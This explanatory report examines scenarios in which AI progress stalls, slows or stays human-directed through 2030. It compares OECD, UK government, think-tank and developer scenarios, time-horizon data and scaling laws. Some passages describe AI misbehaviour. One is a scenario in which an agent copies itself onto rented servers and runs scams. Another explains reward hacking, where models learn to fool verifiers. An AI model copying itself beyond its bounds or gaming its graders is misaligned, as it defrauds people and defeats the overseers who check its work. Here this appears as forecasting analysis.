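# AI progress that stops short of full autonomy: scenarios, evidence and consequences

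## What it means for AI to plateau short of full autonomy

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is fully autonomous in a line of work when it can do all of that work without humans, including choosing goals and judging results. No major sector of the economy runs on fully autonomous AI today. A plateau short of full autonomy is a period of years in which no major sector comes to run that way.

AI could plateau short of full autonomy because it stops improving altogether. It could also plateau while still improving, if it takes over more and more of the typing, searching and calculating but a person still has to decide what is worth doing and whether the result is any good.

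Nobody knows whether such a period is coming. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau (if data or energy runs short, for example), continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research. The evidence for acceleration has grown since the report came out in February 2026.

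### Three things that can level off

At least three things can level off when AI progress slows, so two people can disagree about whether AI is "plateauing" and both be right. One is capability, which is what an AI system can do when someone sets it up well and gives it a fair try. Another is autonomy, which Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, describe as the capacity to operate without external guidance. They count it as one of five dimensions on which AI agents differ, including learning and the pursuit of goals. The last is diffusion, the spread of existing capabilities to more users, firms and countries.

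AI use lags well behind AI capability. In March 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compared the tasks that language models could in theory speed up with the tasks people were actually using Claude for, across 22 categories of occupation. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported a significant gap in nearly every category. Use also varies widely between countries. Bengio and colleagues put it at over half the population in some countries and probably under 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. So if AI stopped improving tomorrow, it would still keep changing workplaces for years.

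Autonomy can lag behind capability as well, partly because capability is uneven, or "jagged", as Bengio and colleagues call it. The leading systems of early 2026 answered expert-level questions in mathematics and science, yet had trouble counting the objects in an image or recovering from basic errors in a long piece of work. The particular failures change with each generation of models, but the consequence for autonomy stays the same. A system that is superb at nine steps of a job and unreliable at the tenth needs a person at the tenth. If that person has to read the first nine steps to make sense of the tenth, the system saves much less work.

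Autonomy is also largely something people choose. A developer can make a model stop for approval before every command, or let the same model run all night and report in the morning. So models can become more capable without becoming more autonomous, and people can give a great deal of autonomy to a system that isn't good enough for it.

### Levels of autonomy

Most attempts to grade autonomy borrow from the scale used for self-driving cars. The blog post *Levels of Autonomy* describes level 0 as an old-school car with no AI. Level 1 covers features such as cruise control and lane-keeping, and at level 5 the car needs no supervision from a driver. Writers have since applied the idea to AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. *From Operator to Manager* (Horowitz, 2026) discusses one such scale, on which people move step by step from operating the system to only observing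 it.

The version that matters most for what follows comes from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI. The paper breaks the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 by how much current AI automates it. O\*NET is the US government's database describing about 1,000 occupations by their tasks, and R&D is research and development.

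| Level | Name | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | AI adds nothing |
| 1 | Marginal | AI is handy now and then for looking things up or polishing text; the work goes on as before |
| 2 | Assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
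| 4 | Leads | AI completes most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects course and approves the output |
| 5 | Autonomous | AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement |

The jump from level 3 to level 4 changes a person's job from assembling the work to supervising it, and the person's approval is still required until level 5. Epoch's researchers acknowledge that the ratings are quite subjective, and that nobody knows which of the tasks AI would have to take over before research could run by itself. For example, human researchers write memos to summarise their findings for each other, but AI systems might not need to.

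An AI system could reach level 5, the top of the scale, on a task that somebody else picked. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) takes an older scale from work on intelligent control published in 1990, which considers who sets the system's objectives. At level 1, a system achieves objectives set by people. At level 2, it can also adapt to changes in its environment, and at level 3, it develops its own objectives.

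Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) illustrates the same distinction with an employee's career. A beginner fixes the export button when asked. A more experienced employee is given a goal, such as finding out why the network slows down under heavy load, and works out the approach alone. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. At the time, Anthropic still saw large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to choose. An AI that did every beginner's task at a company without help would be at level 5 on each of those tasks, but the company would still need its senior staff.

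### Cotra's test: remove the people

Each level describes a single task, so a list of levels can mislead when tasks depend on one another. Suppose AI reaches level 5 on 99 of 100 tasks but cannot do the last one at all. If the other 99 depend on it, all the work stops unless a person does that task.

In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who writes about AI forecasting, proposes a test that avoids the problem. The test asks how much output a sector would lose if people could no longer work in it and the machines had to run alone. Cotra observes that the answer is, and always has been, 100% in every major sector. In farming, for example, ploughs, seed drills and combine harvesters do an enormous amount, but without people they would stand idle and we would starve, just as our ancestors would have in the year 1000.

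The loss from removing people is a separate matter from the loss from removing machines, and the two need not add up to 100%. Cotra reckons that yields would fall by well over 90% if farmers had to give up their machines and work like medieval peasants. Farming therefore depends almost completely on machines and completely on people. (This is why figures on how much AI adds to productivity, however impressive, cannot show that people have become dispensable.)

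Write *Y* for a sector's output with people and machines together, *M* for its output with machines alone, and *P* for its output with people alone. Cotra's three thresholds are then easy to state:

- Adequacy is the first point at which *M* is greater than zero. Machines can just barely limp along by themselves.
- Parity is the first point at which *M* is greater than *P*, so that losing the machines would hurt more than losing the people.
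- Supremacy is the first point at which *M* is greater than *Y*, so that output would rise if the people left.

Chess has passed the last of these. Anyone who wanted to win as many games as possible per dollar would use computers alone. A human with a chess program can still draw against another program by playing every move their own program recommends, but the human then adds cost without improving the play.

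Parity is a weaker condition than it sounds, because it compares the output lost by removing people with the output lost by removing machines without limiting the size of either loss. If machines alone could produce 3% of a sector's normal output and people alone 2%, the sector would have reached parity, yet removing the people would still cut output by 97%. Cotra's earlier definition of "full automation of AI R&D" does limit the loss. It requires that the leading company could fire its whole technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. Cotra calls the 25% figure pretty arbitrary and places this milestone somewhat beyond parity.

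Cotra cares most about AI research and AI production (the chips, factories and power plants behind the models), arguing that these two sectors will set the pace for the rest. The six milestones of the title are three thresholds applied to each of the two sectors. In April 2026 Cotra thought AI research had probably not reached adequacy, because teams of agents left alone would likely get catastrophically stuck and progress would stop within weeks. But Cotra was not sure, since tens of thousands of agents might push research forward a little over the years even while writing large amounts of terrible code. Cotra expected adequacy within the next couple of years and thought parity could follow a couple of years after that.

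The end of a plateau is hard to date. Nobody is likely to notice when machines become just adequate to do research alone, because no company would hand its research over to them at that point. Any claim that AI research has or hasn't reached that point is a guess, since no one has tested it by leaving the machines to work alone. For practical purposes, the plateau in a sector lasts as long as its machines would do so badly alone that no one would seriously consider doing without people.

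### Four terms for the evidence

Much of the argument about plateaus relies on a measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, breaks the calculation into three steps. Researchers first record how long human experts take on a set of tasks, from a few seconds to several hours or more. They then estimate how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. Finally, they find the task length at which that chance drops to the stated rate, which is the model's time horizon.

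The middle step usually uses a logistic curve. If *t* is the time a task takes a person, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the chance of success is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*). This gives one half when *t* equals *h*. The horizon at 80% reliability is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*), which is a quarter of *h* when *β* = 1. A model with a 50% horizon of sixteen hours would then have an 80% horizon of four hours. These hours measure how long a person would take, and the model may finish a "sixteen-hour" task in twenty minutes.

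Horizons have grown very fast. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* gives a horizon of about four minutes for March 2024 and at least sixteen hours for Claude Mythos Preview, a spring 2026 model, which is a 240-fold rise. Newer models have gone further. But Epoch AI's researchers note that the benchmarks behind these figures miss many of the complexities of research, such as coordinating five projects at once with no clear criterion for success or failure.

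A task is checkable if somebody can verify its result quickly and with little effort. Code that comes with tests is checkable, and so is a formal proof, but a business strategy isn't. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four measures, and those three were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily confirm a right answer. If the strongest gains stay in checkable work, people will keep the work that is hard to check.

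Scaling means improving models by using more computing power, more data and more parameters, which are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Developers have scaled models for years and are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres because they expect scaling to keep producing worthwhile improvements. Many predictions of a plateau assume that it will stop doing so, or that something it needs will run out.

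An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run and alter it. Publication is hard to undo, so open-weight models already released stay available, along with whatever people can do with them, regardless of what happens at the frontier (the most capable systems at a given time).

### Four scenarios

A plateau could come about in four main ways. Two of these are a *stall*, in which frontier capability stops rising while existing systems continue to spread, and a *slowdown*, in which capability keeps rising but much more slowly.

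In *human-directed automation*, AI does most of the execution, while people set directions and judge results. The term doesn't imply any particular speed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* includes a future of this kind, in which companies of 100 people could do the work of organisations of 100,000, according to the summary in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This is the strangest of the four to call a plateau, since the economy might be changing faster than it ever has, but it counts as one because the work still depends on those 100 people.

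In a *deliberate limit*, law, agreement or company policy holds autonomy below what is technically possible. Adewumi and colleagues argue for such a limit. They object only to AI that develops its own objectives without responsible human oversight, not to autonomous AI as such, and they decline to set an end date for the restriction because some of their arguments apply indefinitely. Within the industry, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading developers in September 2026 to coordinate a slowdown (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). A coordinated slowdown would hold back capability as well as autonomy, so it goes further than this scenario requires.

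The four scenarios can overlap. Stall and slowdown describe how capability changes over time, human-directed automation describes how people and AI divide the work, and a deliberate limit is a cause. If a chip shortage greatly slowed progress and people kept directing the work, that would be both a slowdown and human-directed automation. The distinctions still matter because the scenarios would end in different ways. A single laboratory could end a stall with one good idea, while a deliberate limit would last until somebody with enough computing power decided to break it.

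### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI companies are the best place to look for full autonomy because they have the strongest models, know best how to use them, and have every reason to automate their own work. As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. But writing code is only the execution part of the companies' work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, is a better source on the rest. It proposes public measures of how much AI research AI itself performs.

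In August 2026, none of the AI research and development that Anthropic measured was fully autonomous, the top level on Epoch AI's automation scale, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude "led" about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February, and more than 90% was at the "collaborates" level or above. A person still supervises and approves the work at the "leads" level, so people had a part in all of the work measured.

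To get these figures, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026, and grouped them into a tree with 542 nodes, 378 of them at the finest level of detail. Claude then investigated how staff and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. Having Claude grade Claude's work on a scale its inventors call subjective is a reason to doubt the 26%, because leniency could affect where the grader drew the line between "collaborates" and "leads". It is much less of a reason to doubt the zero, which a lenient grader would have tended to raise. A bigger concern is that the zero may soon be out of date, since the 26% share was under 1% half a year earlier.

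Later evidence is consistent with this so far. METR, an independent evaluator, examined Anthropic from August to October 2026 with access to internal data. According to the website Globaia, METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier pace, mostly because AI was helping researchers. It also concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers spoke of "signs of life". METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust.

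In November, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own office. They included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee, according to the summary in its *Our latest work*.

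## The scenarios that governments, institutes and developers have published

Several organisations have described what an AI plateau might look like by 2030, mostly so that officials can test their policies against it. They generally decline to say how likely each scenario is. The scenarios are still useful because they have to specify details that a phrase like "progress slows" leaves open, such as which tasks AI can do and what stopped it from doing more. Some of those details have already turned out to be wrong.

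### The OECD's stall and slowdown

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published the most detailed numbers in a February 2026 working paper, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and concludes that the evidence cannot rule out any of them. The experts consulted for it mostly expected something like "Progress Slows" or "Progress Continues", though with little confidence.

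In "Progress Stalls", the best AI systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025. They handle short, clearly defined tasks, but people have to write detailed prompts, supply the context and review the results. On longer tasks, the systems lose track of what they are doing, and they remember things only by keeping notes. Companies continue to refine existing technology and deploy it more widely.

The assumed cause is a limit on existing methods. Bigger models and more training in reasoning stop producing worthwhile gains, or developers cannot get enough computing power and data, or investors withdraw. Nobody invents anything as important as the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. Hobbs and colleagues compare this to passenger aircraft, whose speed rose rapidly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots, because drag climbs steeply near the speed of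 sound. Faster airliners were possible (Concorde flew for decades), but they never became the norm. Similarly, someone might know how to build a better AI system but find that it isn't worth the cost.

There was some evidence for a ceiling when Hobbs and colleagues wrote. OpenAI marketed GPT-4.5 as its largest model and charged $150 per million output tokens (word-sized pieces of text), compared with $10 for the older GPT-4o. Users of the ranking site LMArena did not prefer GPT-4.5. But it scored much higher on a range of benchmarks, and many users may never ask questions that would reveal the difference. The bigger problem is that the scenario requires every source of improvement to run out at about the same time. Hobbs and colleagues themselves think that some useful new algorithms are likely by 2030, and that even disappointing scaling would probably bring small gains.

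In each of two variants of the stall, one ability still improves. The paper scores AI from 1 to 5 on nine abilities, with 5 meaning roughly human level, and a stall leaves all nine at 2 or 3. In "AI as a Narrow Tool", problem solving rises from 2 to 3. AI gets better at proving theorems or supporting medical diagnoses, but it can't chain tasks together to reach a larger goal, so a person still has to plan the job. In "Simple AI Agents", metacognition rises instead, meaning AI gets better at monitoring its own reasoning and noticing when it has gone wrong. People can then hand over simple computer tasks entirely, along with harder work in fields with plenty of training data, such as software.

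"Progress Slows" describes AI that is clearly better than in 2025. The systems answer expert-level questions reliably, reason like a researcher in mathematics and science when the problem is well structured, and finish well-scoped tasks that would take a person hours or days. People still define the tasks and review the important decisions, and the systems remain poor at learning new skills once they are in use. The analogue is antibiotics, which researchers discovered rapidly from the 1940s to the 1960s and then more slowly once they had found the easy ones.

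The main argument for a slowdown is cost. Each generation of OpenAI's GPT models has used roughly 100 times as much computing power as the one before, which makes each one far harder to pay for. But algorithms have also improved. From 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. Investors were also still willing to spend. Goldman Sachs projected that the five highest-spending American companies would put $736 billion into capital expenditure over 2025 and 2026.

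### Where the OECD's numbers come from

Hobbs and colleagues used METR's measurements on seven kinds of task to attach time horizons to each scenario. For the stall, they doubled the horizon of the best system in 2025 once. For the slowdown, they assumed that each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before. If the first doubling takes *T* months, then *n* doublings take *T* × (1.3^*n* − 1) / 0.3 months.

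In software, *T* is seven months. Four doublings take about 43 months and the fifth takes another 20, so by mid-2030 the horizon has doubled between four and five times. Starting from 137 minutes, that gives a horizon between 37 and 73 hours; the paper's figure is "2 days".

| Kind of task | Horizon in 2025 | Doubling time | 2030, stall | 2030, slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific questions | 741 minutes | 2.5 months | 1 day | over 1 month |
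| Mathematics problems | 119 minutes | 2.9 months | 3 hours | 17 days |
| Software engineering | 137 minutes | 7 months | 4 hours | 2 days |
| Driving without intervention | 93 minutes | 20 months | 3 hours | 10 hours |
| Using a computer | 1.8 minutes | 4 months | 3 minutes | 3 hours |
| Navigating websites | 2.5 minutes | 5 months | 4 minutes | 1 hour |
| Simulated robotics | 1.8 minutes | 6 months | 3 minutes | 1 hour |

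The "days" in this table are 24-hour days, not working days. In the row for scientific questions, 741 minutes doubled is just under 25 hours, which the paper lists as one day. A "month" is 43,830 minutes, or about 730 hours, which would take someone on a 40-hour week more than four months to work. The "2 days" of software work in the slowdown is therefore about 48 hours, or six eight-hour working days.

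The paper's annex also appears to contain an error. The text lists a software horizon of 217 minutes for GPT-5, the leading model of August 2025, but the table lists 137. Since 137 minutes is 2 hours and 17 minutes, somebody probably misread "2:17" as 217 minutes. The scenarios use the correct figure of 137, because doubling it gives about four and a half hours, while doubling 217 would give over seven.

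All these horizons are for a 50% success rate. At 80%, GPT-5's horizon on software tasks was only 26 minutes, so the stall scenario's four-hour horizon would fall to under an hour.

### What events have overtaken

The stall scenario in Hobbs and colleagues' OECD paper was out of date by the month it was published. It used information up to October 2025 and put the software time horizon in 2030 at about four hours. METR's figure for February 2026 was 12 hours, according to the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours that spring, and newer models have gone further. AI progress could still stall tomorrow, but it would stall at a much higher level than the OECD paper describes, and people would have far more capable systems to put into wider use.

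The slowdown scenario has fared a little better. Its endpoint of 48 hours is still three times the 16-hour figure. (Reading its "2 days" as two working days, or 16 hours, would make it seem that AI had got there four years early.) But its path to that endpoint already looks too slow, because its formula does not put the horizon at 12 hours until 2027.

The horizon grew about fivefold in the six months after GPT-5, which is more than two doublings. Even the "Progress Accelerates" scenario, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, has only about one doubling in that time. Growth had not begun to slow by early 2026, though it still could.

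AI could still advance rapidly until 2027 and then level off, as Hobbs and colleagues point out. The horizons also leave out messier kinds of work, as the Government Office for Science warns. Events have overtaken some of the scenarios' dates and levels, but the causes they propose are still possible.

### Two slow futures from the British government

The Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers, published five scenarios in June 2026. It built them from six uncertainties, including capability, access to models and adoption, and scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty. The scenarios leave out UK government intervention so that officials can add policies and see what changes.

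"Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier" both score 1 for capability, the lowest mark, but they describe a slowdown rather than a stall like the OECD's. In both, AI is substantially better than in mid-2026. It beats experts at work a computer can check, such as software engineering and cybersecurity, and completes tasks in these fields that would take an experienced person days. It writes nearly all code and handles well-defined errands about as well as a competent human assistant. Skilled people remain better at strategy, setting goals, negotiating and making value judgements. AI speeds up AI research but does not fully automate it.

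Progress slows after 2028 in both scenarios. In "Slow Burn", it slows because developers run short of computing power, current designs reach their limits, and good data on specialised work is scarce. In "Open Frontier", the cause is a geopolitical conflict that disrupts the supply of chips.

The scenarios also differ in who has the models. In "Open Frontier", open-weight models nearly catch up with closed ones. Computing power is scarce, so businesses turn to open-weight models that need less of it. Many companies and countries compete at the frontier, and Chinese systems become the default outside the United States and Europe. "Slow Burn" has a narrower range of developers, and firms tightly restrict their AI because of legal liability, unreliable results and public hostility. As a result, "Open Frontier" scores 3 for adoption and "Slow Burn" scores 1, even though their AI can do the same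 things. "Open Frontier" also has much worse security and more layoffs.

This pairing is the most useful part of the British scenarios. The two worlds have identical AI but turn out very differently, because in one of them anybody can download it. Much of the argument about plateaus is over how capable AI will get, as if the consequences would follow from that.

These scenarios share the assumption that progress will slow after 2028. The Government Office for Science notes that much of the growth in time horizons may come from equally rapid growth in computing power. If so, a shortage of chips or electricity would slow capability too. However, it expects companies to keep finding better ways to build AI into products even if the underlying models improve slowly. Nothing that happened in 2026 counts directly against a slowdown after 2028, so these scenarios are less likely than the OECD's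 to be overtaken by events, but also harder to test.

The office also warns that if slow progress means AI needs a fundamentally new design, developers will look for one, and a sudden breakthrough in the 2030s could catch institutions unprepared after years of calm.

### A stall caused by bad graders

*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes more specifically how progress might stop. Its "Plateau" scenario begins in mid-2025, when AI companies run out of high-quality text from the internet. Making artificial data proves expensive and doesn't help much. The companies therefore rely on training by trial and error, in which a program called a verifier grades each attempt.

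Every field needs its own verifier, and a model often learns to trick the verifier without mastering the task, a problem called reward hacking. Companies use AI to write more verifiers, but these are even easier to trick. AI therefore becomes excellent at tightly defined tasks, while general-purpose agents still lose track of long ones. Meanwhile, a trade war and an economic downturn scare off investors. In 2027 the leading company risks everything on one last training run, which uses five times as much computing power as any earlier public model.

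The scenario then splits into two endings. In "A bright winter", the run produces only modest gains and AI shares collapse, but useful products continue to spread and people have time to adapt. In "Decentralised mayhem", the run succeeds, an open-weight rival catches up within four months, and hackers get hold of it. This second ending is barely a plateau, and it illustrates how a stall can look permanent to everyone until a single experiment works.

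The scenario's timetable has been badly wrong so far. It predicted that by late 2026 progress would level off and companies would be unable to fund bigger data centres. Instead, progress sped up on most of Epoch AI's measures, and funding for data centres continued. The scenario's account of verifiers has held up better, since the fastest gains did come in work that is easy to grade. But that account also predicts that skill at those tasks won't carry over to other work, which the scenario assumes without giving much evidence.

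### Capable AI with people still in charge

In other scenarios, AI keeps improving quickly but people remain involved. In the OECD paper's "Progress Continues" scenario, AI finishes many month-long professional tasks in 2030, while people still give it high-level directions and set the bounds it works within.

The clearest version is Britain's "Augmented Growth", in which AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks and could automate most of what a remote worker does. Agents also do a large share of AI research, although shortages of computing power and data bring diminishing returns. Yet people still review outputs, deal with clients and set strategy. The Government Office for Science gives several reasons, mostly external to the AI, including law, social expectations, practical difficulties and a lack of computing power to run more agents.

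Comparing "Augmented Growth" with another British scenario, "Transformation Economy", shows how much those outside limits matter. Both score 3 for capability, and their descriptions of what AI can do are almost word for word the same. But in "Transformation Economy", competition pushes businesses to accept the legal risks, and agents carry out whole projects with people "out of the loop" for most cognitive tasks. People keep the final say over high-level strategy but use it less and less. Their final say means the scenario formally stops short of full autonomy, but it offers little protection if they don't use it.

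The Government Office for Science doesn't expect "Augmented Growth" to be stable either. It concedes in its outlook to 2040 that the social, legal and physical reasons for keeping people involved may stop applying to more and more jobs. Nothing in the technology itself keeps the scenario stable.

The Centre for Future Generations' "Big AI" scenario has a similar division of labour, but for a different reason. People set objectives and agents carry out complex projects to meet them, but the agents aren't reliable enough to work unsupervised. By the end of 2027 they are like interns who can handle projects of several hours. A few American companies control them, because only those companies can afford the computing power. This timeline also looks slow, since models could already complete software tasks of that length by early 2026.

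The 100-person companies in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* are a more extreme case, because each person would direct as much work as a thousand employees do now. They could choose the goals but personally check only a tiny part of the output. "People direct the work" can therefore describe anything from close daily supervision to a few decisions a year, and the scenarios that use the idea seldom specify how much supervision they involve.

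### Limits that people impose, and how long they have to last

"Diplomacy", also from the Centre for Future Generations, is the main published scenario in which governments deliberately hold AI back. In late 2027, an AI agent copies itself to rented servers and runs scams to make money for a user. Its developer is slow to react, and no one raises the alarm until researchers at a digital forensics nonprofit recognize the agent's writing style in several of the scams. The scams bring in only about $140,000, but the public is alarmed. In 2029, a leading company asks for a formal ban on models above a certain level of capability. The United States and China settle for restricting the public release of more capable models, and let their companies continue developing them in private.

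The compromise in "Diplomacy" limits what the public can use, but capability inside the companies keeps accelerating. In one ending, a treaty lets licensed companies develop models only up to an agreed threshold, which the member countries review every year. In the other, trust between the great powers breaks down. The scenario therefore involves deliberate limits for only part of its course, and they restrict use more than development.

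Three philosophers, Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, come at plateaus from a different direction in *AI Survival Stories* (2025). They start with a simple argument for doom. AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. For humanity to survive, at least one of these two premises has to be false, and the philosophers sort the possibilities into four "survival stories":

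- In a technical plateau, scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research that would make AI extremely powerful.
- In alignment, AI becomes extremely powerful but has goals that keep it from destroying us.
- In oversight, people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying us.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. The probability of that is *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄, where each *p* is the chance that one story fails, given that the ones before it have failed. If, for illustration, every *p* were one half, the probability would be 1/16, or about 6%. Someone who then became certain that no technical plateau was coming would have to double it to 1/8. A person's view about plateaus can greatly change their estimate of the danger, even if they learn nothing new about whether AI can be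 made safe.

The taxonomy has a much stricter standard than the scenarios for 2030, because it requires humanity to survive into the far future. A six-year plateau is therefore a delay rather than a survival story, and its value depends on what people do with the time.

This scheme does not treat human-directed automation as a plateau or as a fifth way for people to survive. If AI becomes extremely powerful while people still choose its goals, they survive because the AI is aligned or because their oversight works.

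### How the published scenarios fit the four names

Published scenarios often match this report's four only loosely, because most authors sort theirs by how fast capability grows, while this report also sorts by why people are still needed.

| Source | Scenario | Closest name | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbs and colleagues | Progress Stalls, with its variants "AI as a Narrow Tool" and "Simple AI Agents" | Stall | AI had passed its 2030 software horizon by February 2026 |
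| Hobbs and colleagues | Progress Slows | Slowdown | Real progress is well ahead of its path |
| Hobbs and colleagues | Progress Continues | Human-directed automation | People set directions and bounds |
| Hobbs and colleagues | Progress Accelerates | None | AI revises its own strategic goals |
| Government Office for Science | Slow Burn | Slowdown | Begins after 2028; firms also restrict autonomy |
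| Government Office for Science | Open Frontier | Slowdown | Begins after 2028; open-weight models nearly catch up |
| Government Office for Science | Augmented Growth | Human-directed automation | Law and custom add an element of deliberate limit |
| Government Office for Science | Transformation Economy | Human-directed automation | Only just: people keep the final say on strategy |
| Government Office for Science | Take-Off | None | People approve advice they struggle to understand |
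| Centre for Future Generations | Plateau | Stall | In one of its two endings, a breakthrough ends the stall |
| Centre for Future Generations | Big AI | Human-directed automation | Agents are too unreliable to work unsupervised |
| Centre for Future Generations | Diplomacy | Deliberate limit | At first limits release more than development |
| Centre for Future Generations | Take-off | None | AI takes over its own development |
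| Anthropic | 100 people doing the work of 100,000 | Human-directed automation | Leaves open how closely people check the work |
| Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne | Technical plateau | Stall | Has to last into the far future |
| Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne | Cultural plateau | Deliberate limit | Has to last into the far future |

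## The view that present methods or supplies will run out

People who expect a stall or a slowdown mostly accept that AI has improved very fast, but they think the improvement has depended on things that run out. They make two arguments, either of which could be right without the other. Some argue that developers will exhaust what today's training methods can teach a model, and that extra computing power won't help much until somebody invents a better way. Others argue that the methods may go on working, but nobody will find enough money, chips or electricity to keep supplying them at the same rate.

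### What scaling laws imply

Developers start building a language model by training it to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining. The model's loss measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls very regularly as computing power rises. The relationship is a power law:

*L* = *k* × *C*^(−*α*)

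Here *L* is the loss, *C* is the computing power, *k* is a constant and *α* is about 0.05. With an exponent that small, doubling the computing power lowers the loss by only 3.4%.

Suppose a model with a loss of 3.0 takes $1 million of computing power to train. Lowering the loss in equal steps would then cost:

| Loss | Cost of computing power | Multiple of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | $1 million | |
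| 2.8 | $4.0 million | 4.0 |
| 2.6 | $17.5 million | 4.4 |
| 2.4 | $87 million | 5.0 |
| 2.2 | $494 million | 5.7 |
| 2.0 | $3.3 billion | 6.7 |

The last step costs an extra $2.8 billion and lowers the loss by exactly as much as the first step did for $3 million. Real text also contains some words that nobody could predict, so the loss cannot fall below a certain level, and steps near that level cost even more.

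None of this means the money is wasted. Nobody buys a model for its loss, and a slightly lower loss may separate a model that can finish a long proof from one that can't. The law also describes a fixed method, and methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given result kept halving every eight months, as it did from 2012 to 2023, developers could get from the top of the table to the bottom in about eight years without spending any more. (That assumes better algorithms would keep coming without bigger computers to test them on, which is doubtful.)

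The most prominent recent support for this view came from Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. The third panel, which reported on 10 November 2026, credits scaling with the main advances in generative AI since 2021 but warns that "the scaling paradigm is running into data and compute constraints" (quoted in Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*). According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, these constraints are a shortage of new, high-quality data and the cost of computing power for the best models.

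That headline overstates the panel's finding. The panel says the frontier is shifting towards reasoning and "inference-time compute" (letting a model work longer on each answer). It also says that if the current pace continues, the next five years should surprise us as much as the last five did. So AI100 is good evidence that one method is becoming very expensive, but much weaker evidence that AI will plateau.

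Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024, had made a similar distinction a year earlier. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports his view that 2020 to 2025 was an age of scaling and that a new age of research would begin in 2026. He is predicting that developers will need new ideas, which arrive less reliably than new data centres. He is hardly predicting that AI will stop improving, since he runs a company that has raised $3 billion.

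### Why training works best on checkable tasks

Reinforcement learning, or graded trial and error, is one way around the shortage of text, and AI companies rely on it in the Centre for Future Generations' "Plateau" scenario. A common version has the model attempt the same problem many times and compares each score with the average. Suppose a model gets a problem right in 4 of 16 attempts. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25. Training then reinforces each right attempt with a weight of 0.75 and discourages each wrong one with a weight of 0.25. If all 16 attempts fail, every score equals the average, all the weights are zero and the model learns nothing, so the method needs problems the model can sometimes solve. It also needs many retries that each use few resources, and a grader that is nearly always right.

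Checkable work such as mathematics and programming meets all these conditions. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, can reject a bad proof however persuasive it sounds. A company, by contrast, gets only one attempt at a business strategy, and luck may decide the result.

The grader's accuracy matters more as the task gets harder. Suppose a model does a task correctly 1% of the time, and the grader passes all the good attempts but also 5% of the bad ones, an error rate that would be respectable for a busy human reviewer. Out of 10,000 attempts, the grader passes 100 good ones and 495 bad ones. About five-sixths of the reward goes to bad attempts, so training mostly teaches the model to fool the grader.

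In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argued that the industry's enthusiasm for this kind of training was evidence against short timelines. AI companies were paying a supply chain of firms to build practice environments, in which models learned to use a web browser or to build financial models in Excel. People don't need a custom-built simulator for every piece of software they might use at work. If AI were about to learn the way people do, Patel argued, this effort would soon be pointless, so the companies' willingness to pay for it suggested that such learning wasn't close.

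A weakness in this argument is that a company might buy practice environments because they are profitable this year, whatever it expects next year. Training in these environments might also make AI good enough at programming to help invent the missing way of learning.

### What the critics think is missing

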